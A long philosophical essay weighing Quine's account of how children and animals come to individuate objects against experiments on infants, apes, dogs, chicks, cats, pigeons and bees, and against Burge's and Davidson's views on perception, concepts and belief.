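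Ten-month-olds who saw two toys come and go one at a time apparently did not infer that there were two. They looked at a single toy for 7.3 seconds and at two for 10.3, much like infants who had watched no toys come and go and preferred to look at two. When the experimenter first brought out both toys together for about three seconds, the preference disappeared. Only 5 of 16 infants then looked longer at two toys, compared with 15 of 16 who had only seen the toys one at a time.

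The infants had noticed that the toys were different. In a further experiment, they quickly grew bored when a duck kept appearing but stayed interested when a duck and a ball alternated. Familiar objects such as bottles and cups did not help them either. Twelve-month-olds succeeded in a similar test.

Carey accepts that "in one sense Quine was right". Ten-month-old infants seem to lack concepts like *duck* and *bottle* that would tell them when they have met a second thing. She suggests that they may take the toy behind the screen to be one object that is sometimes a duck and sometimes a ball. Or they may leave open whether there is one object or two, as someone might after seeing a leaf on the pavement in the morning and a leaf in the same place that evening.

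Neither possibility fits Quine's picture very well. An infant that registers only features should notice when "ball" is missing from a scene that had "duck" and "ball". These infants did badly when they could have found the answer from features alone, and well when the toys were identical and only their paths differed. Hildebrandt nevertheless argues that children begin by registering features and learn to pick out individuals later, through words such as "this" and "that". Such an account needs to explain why ten-month-olds made so little use of differences they had noticed.

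Researchers disagree about the age at which infants succeed. Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues (2012), in *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy*, try to reconcile the many results that followed Xu and Carey's. With simpler scenes, some researchers have found infants using differences between objects at nine and a half months, and in one case at five and a half. If they are right, the ten-month-olds' failure may be due to the demands of the task, which would make it weaker evidence against the view that infants perceive a world of features. The ten-month-olds' success with identical toys does not depend on how this dispute is settled.

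Hearing the toys named may help infants work out that the duck and the ball are two objects. Xu later found that nine-month-olds succeeded if the experimenter named each toy as it appeared. She suggested that telling individuals apart by kind might depend on language and be unique to humans. But success seems only loosely related to vocabulary. In one of Xu and Carey's groups, parents thought that more than half of the ten-month-olds understood "ball" and "bottle", yet the infants still failed with those objects.

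### Apes that search for what is missing

Researchers can test Xu's suggestion on animals that have no language. An animal can also show that it expects to find an object by reaching for it, which is easier to interpret than a long look. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000) had already used reaching with infants in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, letting them search a box for toys. Twelve-month-olds kept reaching if a toy was missing, but ten-month-olds did so only if they had seen both toys at once.

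Mendes, Rakoczy and Call (2008), in *Ape metaphysics*, gave a similar task to 24 chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas. An ape might watch an experimenter put a slice of banana into a box, then reach in and find half a nut, while the banana lay on a false roof inside the box. The experimenter then closed the door and reopened it for 20 seconds. Apes reached in more often, and for longer, than when they had found the food they saw go in. Half of them later found the missing food after the experimenter secretly dropped it from the roof, and none of those apes immediately reached in again.

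Rhesus monkeys had already behaved similarly. *Capuchin monkeys individuate objects based on spatio-temporal and property/kind information* (Kersken, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended the finding to capuchins, using both looking and reaching. These tasks evidently do not require language.

It is less clear that the tasks require a concept of an object. Mendes and colleagues acknowledge that "sophisticated feature-placing" might be enough to explain how the ape responds to the swap. On that account, the ape registered banana, found nut, and still wanted banana. A cook who adds salt to a soup and tastes only sugar will also wonder what happened to the salt, without thinking of salt as a thing to count. The ape's expectation seems to last beyond the moment, but expecting a distinctive trait is enough to explain the search.

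Their grape experiment is more relevant to Quine, although it looks less impressive. The researchers chose grapes as similar as possible in colour, size and shape. Each of 23 apes saw either one or two grapes go into the box, but could find only one because the false roof held back the second. Apes that had seen two searched longer than those that had seen one. After the experimenter gave them the missing grape, they searched for less time but did not reach in significantly less often.

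The grape an ape had eaten and the one it was still looking for had no obvious differences. But two grapes are also more food than one, so an ape might keep searching because it expects more grape, as a thirsty animal expects more water. To test this, an experimenter could compare two small grapes with one large grape of the same total size. Even then, success would show that the ape expects another grape, but would not require it to remember which grape was which.

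Mendes and colleagues doubt, on more philosophical grounds, that tracking a bounded lump through space amounts to thinking about an object, because "How many objects are in this room?" has no definite answer until someone says what kind of object to count. Xu and Carey instead treat *bounded physical object* as a concept that settles what counts as one object and when it is the same object again. The doubt is reasonable for chairs, whose legs and seats one might also count, but it matters less for two mice or two balls, which move separately and have clear boundaries.

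### Dogs, chicks and cats

In tests of object permanence, experimenters check whether an animal still expects something to be there after it has gone out of sight. Usually, the animal watches food disappear behind one of several barriers, and the experimenter notes where it searches. Dogs, cats, bears, jays and many other animals search in the right place. But an animal can do this just by expecting food behind the left barrier, without distinguishing that piece of food from another like it.

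A harder version of the task also hides the food's movement. The experimenter carries the food behind a barrier in a closed container, leaves the food there, and shows the animal that the container is now empty. Some apes still find the food. They cannot do so by returning to where they last saw it, because they never saw it behind the barrier, though they might have learned to look wherever the container went.

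Juliane Bräuer and Josep Call reported in *The Magic Cup* (2011) that dogs, like apes, tell objects apart by their properties in swap tasks, where the food they find is not the food they saw hidden. Quine anticipated this sort of result in his remark about odour. A dog that smells the wrong food has reason to be puzzled whether or not it thinks there are two pieces.

Newly hatched chicks offer a better test, because experimenters can control almost everything the chicks have seen. In *Arithmetic in Newborn Chicks* (2009), Rosa Rugani, Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues raised chicks with five identical objects, which the chicks then tended to follow. At three or four days old, each chick saw three of the objects disappear behind one screen and two behind another. Chicks preferred the screen that hid three. The researchers then moved some of the objects from one screen to the other in full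 view, one at a time. Chicks went to the screen that now hid more, even if the last movement they saw was away from it.

The chicks could not have relied on a distinctive trait, since the objects were identical. They also had to update the total without seeing it. But everything happened within a short time, and a chick could succeed by knowing how many objects were behind each screen without knowing which ones.

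Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-spatial cognition in cats*, tested 50 cats, each alone in a familiar room. A loudspeaker outside the room played the owner's voice calling the cat's name five times, 2.5 seconds apart. The sixth call, in either the owner's voice or a stranger's, came from the same loudspeaker or from another at least four metres away, too far for anyone to have walked between calls. Eight people who could not hear which voice it was watched videos of the cats and rated each cat's surprise from 0 to 4.

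Cats appeared most surprised when their owner's voice suddenly came from a new place. They appeared less surprised when a stranger's voice came from there or when the owner's voice came from the old place. With electronic sounds, the cats reacted to a change of place whether or not the sound also changed. The researchers concluded that cats keep a mental map of where an unseen owner is.

This conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the results. The time cats took to turn towards the second loudspeaker did not show the same pattern as the ratings. When the experimenters played the meows of cats that lived with the subjects, the subjects were most surprised when a different cat called from the new place, contrary to the experimenters' prediction. The experimenters also could not tell whether a cat was surprised to hear its owner in the new place or surprised that she had left the old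 one. A version with a pause long enough for her to walk there would have helped to distinguish the two.

The experiment also leaves both of Quine's explanations open. The owner's voice is a distinctive trait, and a 2.5-second pause could easily fall within a momentary present. A cat that had heard rain outside might be startled to hear it a moment later from inside the cupboard, but we wouldn't conclude that it had been tracking a particular rain.

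### A test with two indistinguishable balls

The design with the empty gap comes closest of these to Quine's example of two identical balls, but it has no long wait and gives the infant no reason to care which ball is which. A test for dogs could add both.

The experimenter uses two plain rubber balls from the same mould and washes them together before each trial. A coin toss decides which is ball A. A feeder on the far wall drops a treat when the dog nudges A, but not when it nudges B. The feeder keeps the smell of food off the balls, and the coin toss prevents scratches from becoming a reliable clue. The dog then watches from behind a gate while A rolls behind a screen on the left and B rolls behind a screen on the right.

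On half of the trials the balls stay there. On the other half they roll out and change sides in full view, so that A ends up on the right. The dog waits for either two seconds or ten minutes. Then the experimenter removes the screens and opens the gate, and an observer who does not know which ball is A records which one the dog nudges first. No treat follows on these trials. The predictions depend on what the dog is doing:

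| What guides the dog | Balls stay, 2 seconds | Balls change sides, 2 seconds | Balls stay, 10 minutes | Balls change sides, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only how a ball looks and smells | chance | chance | chance | chance |
| The side where nudging paid off | A | B | A | B |
| The ball's path, but only within a momentary present | A | A | chance | chance |
| The ball's path, remembered after a delay | A | A | A | A |

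Quine's two explanations predict the first and third rows. His remark that a dog might refuse the wrong ball if its own had vanished fairly recently allows some success in the last column, but a strict version of his view does not. Carey's view of infants predicts that a child too young to talk could choose A after the balls change sides, at least after a short wait. It makes no definite prediction about dogs or about how long a memory should last.

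The most informative trial is therefore the one with a long wait after a change of sides. If 16 dogs each had one such trial and chose at random, 13 or more would choose A in only about one experiment in a hundred.

A failure would be harder to interpret, since a dog might follow the ball and then forget which one it was. To check this, the experimenter could repeat the test with a red ball and a blue ball that dogs can tell apart by brightness. If dogs chose correctly after ten minutes with the red and blue balls, but chose at random between identical balls, Quine's appeal to distinctive traits would look right.

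If the dogs succeeded with identical balls, Quine could say that the feature "treat" had moved with A, and that the dogs merely remembered where it ended up. But since the balls look the same, the dogs could follow that feature from left to right only by connecting it with the path of one ball and remembering the connection later. The two sides would then be describing the same ability in different words.

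### Objects before words

Carey concludes that infants represent physical objects from about four months, long before they have words for them. On her view, they already accept that one object cannot be in two places at once and cannot move from one place to another without passing through the space between. She calls this the Sortal First hypothesis. A sortal is a concept that determines what counts as one thing and what counts as the same thing again. Infants' first sortal is *physical object*, and they add others, such as *duck* and *bottle*, towards the end of their first year.

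This reverses Quine's order, in which a child comes to think of separate things by learning "same" and "another". On this account, the child can learn those words because it already tells one thing from two. That would also explain how pointing to a dog's head and tail can teach a child "same dog", since the child already follows the dog as one body.

The evidence for this order is good. The infants who expected two balls after watching an empty gap had no grammar, and the balls did not differ. Their success is weaker evidence that infants have a *concept* of an object. In defending Quine's view as coherent, Carey herself allows that a child's perceptual system must pick out individuals to register their shapes or decide what to grasp, even if the child's concepts are all like *sand* and *furniture*. She takes this to be part of what Quine meant when he called children "body-minded". Quine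 could therefore attribute the infants' success to perception and still deny that they have the concept, but he would have to give up the claim that nothing in a young child's view of the world separates three bottles from one.

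## Whether perception represents bodies without language

Quine could accept that a baby's eyes and brain pick out bottles and still say that the baby does not yet take there to be any bottles. Tyler Burge thinks this underestimates perception. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argued that seeing a body can be a way of representing it as a body, and that many animals do this without language. Burge (2010) gave a shorter version in *Origins of Perception*, a lecture that Barcellos (2026) has translated into Portuguese. His argument starts from the fact that animals can see a thing as unchanged even when the light it sends to their eyes changes a great deal.

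### One mouse at two distances

Suppose that a mouse 8 centimetres long, not counting the tail, sits side-on to a cat one metre away. The angle that the mouse takes up in the cat's view is its visual angle, θ. It depends on the mouse's length, *s*, and its distance, *d*:

θ = 2 arctan(*s* / 2*d*)

A mouse that spans 4.58° of a cat's visual field at one metre spans 2.29° at two metres. When the mouse moves back that far, its image on the cat's retina becomes about half as long, but the cat presumably does not see the mouse shrink. Psychologists call this size constancy. Similar constancies hold for shape, as when a tilted plate still looks round, and for lightness, as when a white wall still looks white in shadow.

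The visual angle does not settle the size of a thing, because a rat 16 centimetres long at two metres also takes up 4.58°. The cat's visual system must somehow take distance into account, in effect using the formula *s* = 2*d* tan(θ/2):

| What the cat faces | Distance | Visual angle | Length, given angle and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 m | 4.58° | 8 cm |
| Same mouse | 2 m | 2.29° | 8 cm |
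| Rat | 2 m | 4.58° | 16 cm |

An experimenter could use Quine's reward test, with plain models in place of the animals, to find out which of these views a cat treats as similar. If the cat judges size by visual angle, it will treat the near mouse as more like the rat than like the far mouse. If it has size constancy, it will group the two views of the mouse together.

The cat could also get the size wrong. Suppose the experimenter uses lenses to make the far mouse look only one metre away. An object that spans 2.29° at one metre is 4 centimetres long, so the mouse should look half its real length. Burge's argument requires that such mistakes be possible.

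### From constancies to bodies

Burge draws on a tradition in psychology that began with Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century and became mathematically rigorous in the 1970s. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The light that reaches an animal's eyes is compatible with many different scenes.
2. The animal's visual system nevertheless arrives at one of them, through regular processes that favour some possible causes of the light over others.
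3. These processes give the animal constancies. It perceives the same size, shape or colour under very different stimulation, so its visual system has separated what belongs to the distant thing from what belongs to the light on the retina.
4. To explain constancies and illusions, psychologists have to say when the resulting perception is accurate and when it is not. A state whose nature includes being accurate or inaccurate about the surroundings represents them.
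5. Science is the best guide to what kinds of state there are, so animals really do have states that represent their surroundings.
6. The features that animals perceive include being a body, as well as shape, colour and motion.
7. Bees and spiders have constancies without language or beliefs, and many birds and mammals have constancy for objects. An animal can therefore represent bodies without language and without general principles about when one body is the same as another.

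Burge uses "represent" more narrowly than many biologists, who apply it to any state that reliably varies with something else, such as a plant's sensitivity to light. Burge calls this mere registration of information. A moth can fly towards a lamp by turning to whichever side of its body receives more light, and an ant can find its way home by keeping a running total of its steps and turns. Burge thinks scientists can often explain this behavior completely without saying that any state of the animal is accurate or inaccurate.

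Step 6 matters most for the cat, and constancy alone does not establish it. A shadow 8 centimetres long has the same visual angles as the mouse, and a cat could see it as the same size at both distances. Coliva (2012) reports in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity* that, for an animal to represent bodies as bodies, Burge also requires it to tell a three-dimensional figure from its background, represent the figure as cohesive and bounded, and track it over time. The animal need not track the figure in motion or behind a screen. A cat could therefore meet Burge's conditions and still fail a test in which two identical balls change places and then stay hidden for ten minutes.

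On this account, a cat that stalks a clockwork mouse correctly perceives a body, and is mistaken only if it also perceives the toy as food. A cat that chases a laser dot makes a more basic mistake if it sees the dot as a body, but not if it sees only a moving bright patch. Finding out which it sees would require testing whether the cat treats the dot as cohesive and bounded in three dimensions.

### Does Quine ask too much of a perceiver?

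Burge opposes a view he calls Individual Representationalism. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness*, a reply to Burge, quotes his definition of it as the view that "constitutive conditions on objective representation must be represented by the individual". Suppose an animal can track a mouse only if it treats bodies as moving along continuous paths. On this view, a cat tracking a mouse would have to grasp that principle itself. Burge thinks the cat's visual system only needs to operate in accordance with it. The solar system obeys Kepler's laws without representing them, and similarly a cat can have size constancy without knowing any trigonometry.

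A review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how Burge applies this charge to Strawson and Quine. He takes Strawson to require that anyone who singles out a body be disposed to accept general principles for counting it as the same body over time. He takes Quine's slogan "no entity without identity" to mean that a creature can represent things of some kind only if it can represent the general conditions under which they are the same or different, which requires plurals, pronouns and quantifiers. Infants and animals would not meet these requirements, but Burge thinks psychologists have shown that both perceive particular things.

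The charge is fair against anyone who thinks that perception depends on language, but Quine did not think so. He allowed that a cat can perceive that it is raining. In his first Stanford lecture, he said that the stage between the sense receptors and perception concerned him least. The Notre Dame reviewer finds Burge's general criticism devastating but some of his readings uncharitable. The reviewer also points out that Quine had credited natural selection with giving animals standards of similarity that "run with the grain of nature".

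A review in the journal *Crítica* (2012) makes a related complaint. Burge distinguishes the question of how a creature can represent its physical surroundings from the question of how it can conceive of them as independent of any mind. The reviewers think he judges his opponents almost entirely by how well they answer the first question, although they were often also interested in the second, and in language and belief.

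The charge weakens Quine's argument about two identical balls more. Quine observed that judging whether this is the same ball again relies on a general picture of how things persist and move, and he concluded that the judgement belongs to theory. But if a visual system can work in accordance with such a picture without representing it, a creature might keep track of a ball without having any theory. Burge's examples make this plausible for a ball that stays in view, but they give much weaker support to the idea that perception could do what Quine does when he works out whether the penny in his pocket is last week's penny.

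### Why Quine stopped at similarity

Quine knew about perceptual constancy. "We are extraverted, and so are other animals," he told his Stanford audience, meaning that animals respond to things in the world rather than to the images on their retinas. His example, which Burge could easily have used, was an animal that responds in much the same way to its prey from different angles. But Quine concluded only that these glimpses of the prey are similar for the animal.

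One reason is that Quine chose to treat a perception first as an event in the nervous system, and to leave for later the question of what it is a perception *of*. Similarity is then a relation between such events. The cat's glimpse of the mouse at one metre is more like its glimpse at two metres than like its glimpse of the rat, but this comparison relates the glimpses only to each other, not to a mouse. Quine suggested that what psychologists call a Gestalt, a pattern that people perceive as a whole, might be defined as a class of similar perceptual events. On this approach, size constancy is a fact about which glimpses an animal groups together.

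Animals can also group glimpses of things that are not bodies. A white wall looks white in sun and in shade, but one cannot count whiteness. An animal may respond similarly to rain on the roof and rain on its fur. If similar responses were enough for reference, a cat would refer to rain as well as to mice. But Quine thought that not even "It's raining" refers to anything. He therefore treated reference as a separate question about speech, asking what counts as referring, how people could learn to do it, and why they refer to bodies in particular.

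Burge could object that this leaves out why the cat groups the glimpses as it does. The near and far views of the mouse differ in visual angle, but both are views of a thing 8 centimetres long. Quine could accept this, since he was happy for a scientist to name the distant cause of a response. They disagree more sharply about the experiment with lenses. Burge would say that the cat sees the mouse as smaller than it is, while Quine could say that the cat responds as it normally would to a mouse 4 centimetres long at one metre. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour, but only Burge's implies that the cat's own state is inaccurate.

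### How much vision science can settle

Burge thinks vision scientists have already settled whether perception represents bodies without language, because they cannot explain illusions without saying that some perceptions are inaccurate. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge says psychologists should not have to explain "representation" in the terms of physics or biology, since they have explained a great deal with the notion as it stands. He thinks philosophers who distrust the notion got their suspicion from Quine.

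Quine held that philosophers have no vantage point outside science, so if the best theory of vision implies that cats represent bodies, a follower of his seems to have no grounds for overruling it. The follower could ask whether scientists might one day replace "represents a body" with a description of nerves and surroundings, without losing anything. Burge replies that no replacement proposed by a philosopher explains nearly as much as the psychologists do. That is a good reason to keep the term for now, and it means the sceptic has to produce a replacement, but it does not show that nobody ever will.

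Some critics doubt that scientists all use "representation" in the same way. Coliva notes that, as Burge admits, they often apply the word to states that he says cannot be accurate or inaccurate. She concludes that he is offering a rational reconstruction of their practice, which the science may not fully support.

One test case is the salmon, which travels thousands of miles and then uses smell to find its way back to the stream where it hatched. Burge denies that this is perception because he thinks the salmon can follow chemical traces without representing where anything is. The Notre Dame review objects that the fish recognises one particular odour in a constantly shifting mixture, and that many researchers now think smell has constancies of its own. In the lecture, Burge calls whether smell has constancies an empirical question and says that if it does, it is partly perceptual.

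It is hard to say what would count as finding perceptual constancies. Every sensory system tolerates some variation in stimulation, and Burge says that only some of this tolerance is *perceptual* constancy. He admits that defining perception in terms of perceptual constancies would be circular, and he does not try to explain perceptual constancy in other terms. Instead, he relies on scientists explaining the two kinds of case differently, but people disagree about which kind of explanation fits the salmon. Philosophers have continued to debate the matter, and Schulte (2021), in *The nature of perceptual constancies*, gives Burge's claim as one reason constancies have become a major topic in the philosophy of mind.

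Vision in mammals is a much clearer case, but even there the science may not support saying that a cat perceives a mouse as a mouse. Burge thinks perceptual systems represent shape, colour, motion and body, and possibly danger or food. He sometimes includes prey, but the *Crítica* review objects that he gives no example of a perceptual process that produces a representation of prey as such. A cautious reader of Burge would therefore say that the cat perceives a small, moving body of a certain shape, and leave open whether it perceives that body as a mouse.

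Burge also responds to Quine's rabbit parts. In the interview, he says perceptions are likely to be about the kinds of things biologists mention when they explain how animals eat, mate and find their way, which tends to exclude collections of undetached rabbit parts. This response is part of a broader view he calls anti-individualism, on which an animal's relations to its environment partly determine what kind of perceptual state it is in. *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke* (Burge, 2014) lists developing this view for perception first among the four main contributions of his book.

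Quine could reply that the biologists' words are open to reinterpretation, so that "rabbit" in a zoology textbook might be true of rabbit stages. This is right if his argument about translation works at all. But the argument then applies to zoologists as much as to cats, so it gives no special reason to deny that animals represent bodies.

### Representing a body and positing one

According to Burge, every perception has one part that picks out a particular thing and another that attributes some feature to it. He compares its form to a phrase such as "this body", with "this" applied on a particular occasion. A cat that sees two mice might therefore have a perception of the form "this body and that body". An observer who describes what the cat perceives with whole sentences such as "Mouse-pair" would miss this structure, because such sentences only indicate that a feature is present in the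 scene. If Burge is right, perception already separates one mouse from another, which Quine thought a child could do only after learning some grammar.

Burge does not, however, think that perceptions have the form of sentences. In the lecture, he says that they contain no "if", "or", "every" or "some", and probably no "not". When a spider turns away from a strand that does not lead to its prey, Burge thinks it sees a gap where it anticipated a continuous path, rather than seeing that the strand is *not* a route. The spider can perceive features only as features of the things it is perceiving, whereas a person can think that every planet and moon is a body without picking out any of them.

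Quine's test for ontology requires variables and quantifiers, and on Burge's account perception has neither. If the test is right, a cat that represents bodies may still have no ontology. Burge would say this shows that the test has little to do with perception. But he and Quine could agree that the cat can see a particular mouse, and that seeing it does not amount to thinking that there is some mouse or other in the barn.

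Coliva points out that many philosophers would accept that perception presents objects as objects, but would say that reference proper begins with thought and inference. She also finds Burge's account of the step from perception to thought too sketchy. Burge replies in effect that even insects pick out particular things, so philosophers should stop asking how thought makes this possible. In his view, they should instead explain how a creature comes to use an idea like *body* when it is not picking anything out.

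In his later book *Perception*, Burge (2022) develops a formal semantics for perceptual states and explains how their structure fits into an iconic format, roughly that of a picture. In his example of the bristling white cat, Quine posited an object so that whiteness and bristling would belong to the same thing. In a picture they belong together because the same region shows both, and no variable is needed. But a picture alone cannot show that this is the cat that ate the spoiled fish last week. For that, a creature must connect what it sees with something it no longer sees. Burge's conditions for representing a body do not require this, so representing a body is less demanding than positing one in Quine's full sense.

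In a 1988 proposal quoted in the Notre Dame review, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argued that even picking out objects depends on a mechanism "that begins to operate at the point where perception ends". Burge replies that in some clear cases vision picks out objects without help from the other senses. The reviewer accepts these cases but objects that they seem fairly rare on Burge's own account, which allows perception to represent only a short list of features. The disagreement matters little for the cat, because neither Burge nor Spelke thinks that the mechanism needs language.

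## When a discrimination counts as a concept

Whether a cat has concepts is a separate question from whether it picks out bodies, since it might have a concept of rain, which is not a body. Psychologists have mostly tested for concepts by training an animal on examples of some class, such as trees, and then seeing whether it can sort new examples.

Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. They widely agree that the concept *dog* picks out dogs, but agree on little else about what concepts are, as Roskies (2004) notes in *Enzo and Me*. She imagines two people tasting the same Bordeaux. One can only call it a fantastic red, while the other, who knows wine, notices cassis and a hint of butterscotch. On one view, the wine may taste the same to both, and the first taster merely lacks the concepts to describe it. If people can discriminate more than they have concepts for, animals presumably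 can too.

### Pigeons that sort photographs

In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to peck a key when a photograph contained people and not to peck when it contained none. The people varied in number, age, clothing and distance from the camera, and the birds could also sort photographs they had never seen.

In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) extended the method to trees, water and one particular woman. Each of eleven pigeons learned one of these classes. In each daily session a bird saw 80 slides, about half of them from its class. Pecking at those slides brought grain at irregular intervals, while pecking at the others brought nothing and could keep the slide on the screen for longer. Some of the trees were distant or half hidden, and the pictures without trees included celery and a vine on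 a wall. The water slides ranged from an aerial view of the Atlantic to small puddles, but snow and ice did not count as water.

After about 75 sessions, the researchers ran ten sessions with new pictures only. For pictures in the class, they counted only the pecks a bird made before the first grain arrived, so that it could not use the food to tell which pictures belonged. Forty pictures from the class and 40 from outside it make 1,600 pairs. A bird's score was the share of these pairs in which it pecked faster at the picture from the class, so guessing would give about 0.5. The average was 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman. The birds did as well as they had in sessions that included familiar pictures, so they had not simply memorised the slides.

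The pigeons learned to discriminate trees, water, and a particular woman by the same procedure. People can count trees but not water, and the woman is a single individual, but nothing in the results shows that the pigeons treated her as one person who kept returning. They may have responded to her much as they responded to water, as something present in some scenes and absent from others. An observer could list all three as occasion sentences.

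Pigeons have since learned many other classes. *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso* (Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita, 1995) reports that pigeons trained to tell the two painters apart correctly sorted paintings they had not seen before. Vokey and Tangen note in *Learning an Artist's Style* that the birds also extended the distinction to other impressionist and cubist painters. The review *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* mentions pigeons that distinguished benign from malignant breast tissue. Few people would conclude that these birds have a concept of cubism or cancer, so sorting new examples correctly does not seem to be enough for having the concept that people would use to sort them.

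### What the pigeons relied on

Later experiments examined which features of the pictures mattered. In one, experimenters trained four pigeons to sort photographs by whether they contained people, then cut the photographs into squares and shuffled them. Even with 256 squares, most of them too small to contain a whole face, the birds could still sort many of the familiar pictures, probably by recognising patches of colour. They did much worse with shuffled versions of new pictures.

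The same experimenters also pasted people onto backgrounds from pictures without people. The two pigeons that had earned food for pecking at pictures with people treated the composites as pictures with people, even when the person was unfamiliar. The other two had earned food for pecking at pictures without people, and their responses fell somewhere in between. The birds had apparently learned both what people look like and what particular pictures look like, and their training affected which they relied on more.

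*Target-defining features in a "people-present/people-absent" discrimination task by pigeons* reports that hands and arms were good predictors of a pigeon's response, but legs and skin colour were not, and a silhouette was not enough. Pictures of other primates helped to show that the effects of the features added up, so pigeons could treat a picture with enough of them as showing a person, although no single feature was essential. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think that pigeons typically reduce complicated pictures to a few visual features.

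People rely on such features too, so this doesn't by itself show that pigeons lack a concept. A more serious problem is that the experimenter decides what counts as a mistake. If a pigeon pecks at a picture of a waxwork, it may get no grain, but it cannot discover that the figure was not a person. Pigeons may not even take a photograph to be a picture of anything.

### Bees that match a sample

An animal's success seems harder to explain by particular features when the task depends on how two things are related. *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect* (Giurfa, Zhang and Jenett, 2001) reported such success in honeybees. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes the method. A bee passed a coloured disc at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then reached a fork with a blue disc in one arm and a yellow disc in the other. It found sugar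 water only in the arm whose disc matched the one at the entrance. The entrance disc was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow, so always choosing blue did not work.

After 60 trials, the experimenters replaced the colours with black and white stripes, either vertical or horizontal. The bees chose the stripes that matched the sample, although they had never seen stripes in the maze. Bees trained on stripes did the same with colours. Other bees learned to choose whatever did not match. Bees even transferred what they had learned from smells to colours. Giurfa argues that simple association cannot explain this, because associating sugar with blue would not lead a bee to prefer one pattern of stripes to another.

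Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain*, put the bees' average success at around 75 percent, where guessing would give 50. They also built a model of how a bee might do it. Certain cells in a bee's brain respond up to half as strongly when the bee meets the same stimulus again within a few minutes. The model uses this as follows:

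1. The bee passes the sample, and the cells that respond to it become less active.
2. At the fork, the matching pattern produces weak activity and the other pattern produces strong activity.
3. A second group of cells has a high threshold, so only the unfamiliar pattern activates it.
4. These cells discourage approach. If the bee approaches the unfamiliar pattern and finds no sugar, their influence grows. If it finds sugar, their influence shrinks.

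The model learned at about the same rate as real bees and transferred its learning to new patterns, using a single signal that was present only when a pattern was new. If bees work this way, their "same" is close to the occasion sentence "Seen just now". It is also only sameness of appearance. The blue disc in the arm is a different disc from the one at the entrance, so the task does not require a bee to tell a returning object from another just like it.

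The model shows that a simple mechanism would be enough, but that doesn't mean bees lack a concept, since human concepts must depend on some mechanism too. Two studies give other reasons for caution about bees. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, studied a test in which bees seem to learn "above" and "below". They found that bees could pass the test without using the spatial relation, by flying in a fixed pattern and inspecting the shapes one after another. For instance, a bee that always looks at the lower shape first only has to learn which shape to expect there. In *Prior associations affect bumblebees' generalization performance in a tool-selection task*, bumblebees appeared to have a concept when the experimenters tested them with blue and orange or red, but not with yellow and orange or red.

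Giurfa points out that bees can transfer a learned relation to new stimuli, which is the standard experimenters apply to vertebrates. If that standard is right, concepts are common and require fairly little cognitive ability. Philosophers who think otherwise have proposed several further conditions.

### Malcolm's dog and Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog does not notice and stands barking at the oak. Malcolm thought it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The dog has made a mistake, but Donald Davidson held that to have a belief, it must also be able to understand that it might be mistaken.

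Donald Davidson held that someone with a concept of cat classifies things as cats while understanding that they may not belong in that class. Without some such condition, he warned, the ability to tell moist from dry would be enough to count as having a concept, and we would have to credit olive trees with concepts.

Davidson also had doubts about what the dog could be thinking. Couto (2022) illustrates them with a dog called Fido that wags its tail when its owner comes home. If the owner is the President of the United States, nothing Fido does seems to settle whether it believes that the President is home. Davidson thought, too, that a belief about a tree requires many others, such as that trees have leaves and do not fly. These points make it hard to describe a dog's beliefs precisely, but they do not show that dogs have no beliefs.

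His main argument concerns what philosophers call propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it like this:

1. A creature with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has a concept of belief.
3. A creature with a concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature with propositional attitudes has language.

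Davidson supported the second premise with an example about surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket and then find the pocket empty. If I am surprised, I have realised that my belief was false, which is more than ceasing to expect a coin. By contrast, in the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, Murphy describes male wasps that try to mate with an orchid that looks like a female wasp. A man who embraced a plant that looked like a woman could believe it was a woman and later discover his mistake. Murphy thinks the wasp just acts, without any belief that could be mistaken.

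Davidson based the third premise on what he called triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. Murphy imagines two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. One evening, in poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as it would to a gazelle. The other monkey sees both the lion and the wrong response. A monkey alone could make the same mistake but would have nothing to compare its response with. Davidson thought that creatures get the idea of a mistake from this kind of communication.

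Roskies objects that this explanation doesn't require speech, since the monkeys could respond to each other's actions. She also thinks it is circular. The second monkey's response can reveal a mistake only if the first already treats that monkey as part of a world outside its own mind, which is what the explanation was supposed to account for.

### Three senses of "concept of belief"

Roskies argues that the whole argument depends on an ambiguity. She distinguishes three things that "concept of belief" could mean, and finds a problem with each:

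| Sense | What it requires | Every believer has it? | Only speakers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Understanding that someone can have a false belief | Apparently not, if children acquire it at about four | Apparently not, if infants already have it |
| Intermediate | Attributing to others mental states that help explain what they do | Davidson gives no good reason to think so | Doubtful, given evidence from infants |
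| Deflationary | Recognising that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Plausible | No, since infants and monkeys can be surprised |

Psychologists test for the robust sense by asking a child where someone will look for an object that was moved while she was away. In the classic tests, children under about four say she will look where it really is. But a child of two or three can say she thinks the ball is under the bed, and hardly anyone would deny that she has beliefs. Some researchers think simpler tests show an understanding of false belief at 15 months, which would mean that children acquire this understanding before they have much language. So either the second premise or the third is false. Roskies allows that the infants may understand something less than belief, in which case their success would not refute the third premise.

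For the deflationary sense, she cites infants who look longer when a screen drops to reveal one toy instead of two. Monkeys react similarly. She concludes that both compare the scene with what they expected and give priority to what they see, which requires no language.

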